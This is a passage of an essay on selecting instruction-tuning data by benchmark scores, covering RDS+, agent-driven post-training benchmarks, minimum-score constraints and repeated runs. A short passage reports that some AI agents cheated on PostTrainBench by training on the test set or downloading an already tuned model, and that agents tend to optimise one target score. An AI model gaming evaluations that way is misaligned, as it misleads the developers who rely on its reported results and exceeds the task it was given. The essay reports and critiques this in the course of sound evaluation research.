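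Han and Huang also write that training on the full datasets did worse than selection on nearly every test, which is a fair summary for GPT4-Alpaca. For Llama trained on WizardLM, however, the full dataset gave the best length-controlled win rate and the best scores on BBH and GSM8K, so every selection method lowered performance on maths, which GSM8K tests.

Many papers on selection still lead with an average score. *Instruction Data Selection via Answer Divergence* (2026) reports that its method had the best average in all six settings, which combined three data pools with two models. The relative gains over the next-best method were about 2% to 3% on a Llama 3 model and 1% to 2% on a Qwen2.5 model. In Xia and colleagues' tests, the best random draw for Llama 3 on OpenHermes beat the worst by 4.6% in relative terms, so none of these gains would be convincing on its own. Coming first in all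 six settings is better evidence, but it doesn't show which skills improved.

#### Selection for several tasks at once

Selection works better when it uses examples of the intended task. In *Large-Scale Data Selection for Instruction Tuning*, Ivison, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested nine approaches on the full source data of Tülu 2, a pool of 5.8 million examples. Several of these compare each example in the pool with a query set of tens to hundreds of examples of the task the developer cares about.

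The best method, RDS+, runs each example through the language model and averages the model's internal representations, weighted by position. It then measures how similar each pool example is to each query. To build a dataset for one task, it goes through the queries in turn, adding the most similar unused example for each until the budget is full. For several tasks, it cycles through them in the same way so that no single task fills the budget.

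Llama 2 7B averaged 50.9 across seven tasks when trained on 326,000 examples that RDS+ had selected for all seven at once. It averaged 47.5 with a random sample balanced across data sources and 49.5 with the hand-built Tülu 2 mixture. Most of the other selection methods did worse than the balanced random sample. IFD scored 57.4 on AlpacaEval, well above RDS+'s 45.6, but only 17.0 on SQuAD, a test of finding answers in a passage, where random selection scored 87.9.

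RDS+ has an advantage in this comparison because its queries resemble the benchmarks used to score it. When the queries came from WildChat instead, its average fell to 47.8, about the same as balanced random selection. With queries from Arena-Hard, the set of difficult chat requests, it averaged 50.4. Ivison and colleagues take this result as a sign that a high-quality query set generalises to tasks it doesn't contain.

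Their own results on a second pool contradict this. They selected 939,000 examples from the unreduced Tülu 3 data and trained Llama 3.1 8B:

| Benchmark | Balanced random sample | Tülu 3 mixture | RDS+, queries from all seven tasks | RDS+, queries from Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 62.1 | 62.2 | 62.5 | 57.0 |
| GSM8K | 76.0 | 74.3 | 77.6 | 78.7 |
| BBH | 68.6 | 68.2 | 66.6 | 59.7 |
| TyDiQA | 68.8 | 67.4 | 72.1 | 49.4 |
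| HumanEval | 87.2 | 83.8 | 83.8 | 75.7 |
| SQuAD | 87.4 | 85.5 | 90.2 | 66.3 |
| AlpacaEval | 72.4 | 71.9 | 80.2 | 84.5 |
| Average | 74.7 | 73.3 | 76.1 | 67.3 |

Choosing data for its similarity to hard chat requests gave the best AlpacaEval and GSM8K scores in the table, but the worst scores on the other five benchmarks. The TyDiQA score was almost 23 points lower than with data selected for all seven tasks. The method, pool, budget and base model were the same, so the choice of queries explains the difference, apart from run-to-run noise.

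The Tülu 3 mixture also ranks below random data in the table. But the seven benchmarks include neither IFEval nor any safety test, the two areas where the mixture had its largest leads over a rival dataset. Adding such tests could easily change the ranking.

### Agents that train for one benchmark

Some developers now have an AI agent both choose the data and train the model. *PostTrainBench* (2026) tests how well agents do this. Each agent gets ten hours on one graphics processor to raise a small base model's score on a target benchmark. The best agent in the paper reached 23.2% overall, compared with 51.1% for the models' official instruction-tuned versions. But on a test of calling software functions, one agent raised a 4-billion-parameter Gemma model to 89%, above the official version's score.

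The overall score deals with unequal spread by weighting the benchmarks. The weight of benchmark i is

$$w_i \propto \frac{1}{s_{\text{instruct},i} - s_{\text{base},i}}$$

where the two scores belong to the official instruction-tuned model and the base model. If official tuning adds 60 points on one benchmark and 15 on another, the second gets four times the weight. Closing the whole gap on either then adds the same amount to the total. The drawback is that noise on a benchmark with a small gap also counts for more.

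In *AutoTrainess*, Yu, Yin and colleagues (2026) built a system that gives such agents fixed procedures for preparing data, training and testing. The agent must inspect the benchmark's scoring scripts and chat templates before choosing a format for its training examples. It then checks that the examples match what the benchmark will present. With GPT-5.4 as the agent, the system raised the overall score from 23.2 to 26.9.

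The paper gives examples of how the agent uses this information. For GPQA, the early gains came from adding multiple-choice science questions and keeping GPQA's answer format. For HumanEval, the agent first standardised the format of its programming tasks and then added synthetic ones. For Arena-Hard, it mixed long requests to polish or rewrite text. Across all the runs, using data similar to the benchmark was among the changes most often followed by an improvement, in 8 of 26 cases. Changing the chat template helped in 7 of 31 cases.

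Part of this improvement is legitimate. A base model that answers in the wrong form is of little use, and a developer who wants multiple-choice answers should train for them. But an agent that can see how the test works will learn to satisfy it, and *PostTrainBench* scores each run only on the target benchmark, so a model that improves at rewriting still counts as a success if it gets much worse at arithmetic. *PostTrainBench* already has scripts for seven tests, so someone could run all seven on each finished model and report any losses alongside the gain.

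Pressure to raise one score can also lead to cheating. Some agents in *PostTrainBench* trained on the test set, and others downloaded an already instruction-tuned model. Yu and colleagues check for leaked test questions, which addresses training on the test set but not the neglect of other skills.

*TrainExplorer* (2026) compares a newer agent of this kind with AutoTrainess on the same seven benchmarks. *Training LLM Agents to Automate LLM Post-Training with RSI-Dojo* (2026) describes a way to generate many post-training tasks, so that a model can learn to do post-training itself. If these tasks reward only the target score, the model will probably learn to ignore scores on other benchmarks.

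### When one score is enough

Choosing data by a single score has advantages. Testing a model on one benchmark takes little compute, which matters when there are hundreds of candidates. A single score also makes the decision clear. With a dozen scores, someone who prefers a dataset can usually find a benchmark on which it does well, and fixing the headline score before training prevents that.

Choosing by one score can also make sense for someone who needs only one skill, because a targeted selection can give most of the benefit of a shared dataset about thirty times its size. Ivison and colleagues trained Llama 2 7B on 10,000 examples selected for GSM8K, and it scored 33.9, compared with about 17 for random samples of that size and 35.2 for a shared dataset of 326,000 examples chosen for seven tasks. On AlpacaEval, the small targeted selection did better than the shared dataset (53.5 against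 45.6). Across the seven tasks, separate selections of 10,000 examples averaged 50.5, almost the same as the shared dataset's 50.9.

This works only if the benchmark resembles the real use. GSM8K consists of clean word problems with one numerical answer, so it is a reasonable guide for software that solves such problems but a poor one for software that teaches children to solve them. A tool built for a narrow purpose may also receive inputs outside that purpose. The high toxicity of the model trained on Code-Alpaca might not matter in a code editor, but it would in a public chat window.

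### Better ways to choose

#### A minimum for each skill

A developer can keep a headline score and add limits that no candidate may break:

$$\text{choose } d \text{ to maximise } H(d), \quad \text{subject to } S(d,b) \ge m_b \text{ for every } b$$

H is the headline score and m_b is the lowest acceptable score on benchmark b. With these minimums, a high win rate can't make up for a collapse in another skill, as it could if the scores were averaged.

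If a developer rejects any dataset that lowers a score by more than five points from the base model, only CoT and Code-Alpaca pass on all five benchmarks in the Tülu table. If the developer also requires an AlpacaEval win rate of at least 50%, no single dataset passes, but Wang and colleagues' Human+GPT mixture does. A developer who looked only at the AlpacaEval score would choose ShareGPT instead.

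Strict limits are sensitive to noise. CoT's loss on HumanEval is 4.9 points, so one more failed problem would have ruled it out. It makes sense to set limits wider than the usual variation between runs, or to retrain any candidate that is close to a limit. It is also best to choose the limits before seeing the scores, since otherwise it is easy to set them so that a favourite passes.

#### A stated use

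The weights and limits should depend on what the model is for. For a maths tutor that talks with students, the Human+GPT mixture is a better choice than CoT, which has the best GSM8K score, or ShareGPT, which has the best chat score. The mixture scores 40.5 on GSM8K and 56.5 on AlpacaEval, while the CoT model wins only 6% of chat comparisons and the ShareGPT model solves only 27% of the GSM8K problems. For software that extracts short answers from documents in many languages, SuperNI, CoT or Flan V2 would be a better choice than the mixture because all three score higher on TyDiQA.

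Diddee and Ippolito reach a similar conclusion about automatic selection. They consider general instruction following too broad a target, because a method can improve the few skills tested while damaging others. They recommend selection mainly when the developer knows the intended task. The RDS+ results support this recommendation, since selection helped most when the queries came from the tasks themselves and did far more harm when they came from only one kind of task.

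The intended use of a general assistant is harder to define because people will ask it almost anything. Minimum benchmark scores matter more for this kind of model, and a developer could weight the benchmarks based on a sample of real requests instead of treating them equally.

#### Repeated runs

Xia and colleagues' random draws give a rough idea of how many runs a comparison needs. For Llama 3 on OpenHermes, the standard deviation σ of the five GSM8K scores is about 2.5 points. If a developer trains n models on each of two datasets, the standard error of the difference between their averages is

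$$\sigma\sqrt{2/n}$$

With one run each, the standard error of the gap is about 3.5 points, so a convincing gap should be at least around 7 points (two standard errors). With three runs each, about 4 points is enough, and with five, about 3. These figures include variation from drawing different examples. For a fixed dataset, only training randomness remains, so fewer runs may be enough.

Picking the dataset with the highest score also tends to overstate how good it is. If twelve datasets were equally good and their scores varied with a standard deviation of 2.5 points, the highest score would be about 4 points too high on average, purely by chance. One remedy that takes little extra compute is to train on each candidate once, retrain on the top few with new seeds, and compare those using only the new runs. Ivison and colleagues averaged three runs for their random baselines but used only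 one for each selection method, so the baseline scores are more reliable.

#### Tests unseen during development

Repeated runs won't reveal that a dataset raises a test score more than it improves the skill being tested. To detect this, a developer needs tests that played no part in choosing the data. *Tulu 3* divided its benchmarks into a development set, which guided decisions, and an unseen set, whose scores the team didn't look at while developing the models. A data mixture that produces good scores on the first set and poor scores on the second is probably fitted to particular tests.

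The Tülu 3 team wrote some of its persona data around the 25 types of demand in IFEval, so the IFEval gain from that data can't show whether the model learned to follow instructions in general or just those types. Testing the model on other types of demand could show which it learned.

Both of the team's test sets cover every skill it targeted, except that the unseen set has no safety test. This gap matters because new prompts would help reveal a model that passes the familiar safety tests by refusing too many requests.

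If a team changes its mixture after seeing the scores on an unseen test set and then tests on it again, that set has become a second development set. This would happen quickly with agents such as AutoTrainess, because they test and retrain many times in a few hours. The agent therefore must not have access to the final tests, which should cover skills that nobody asked it to improve.
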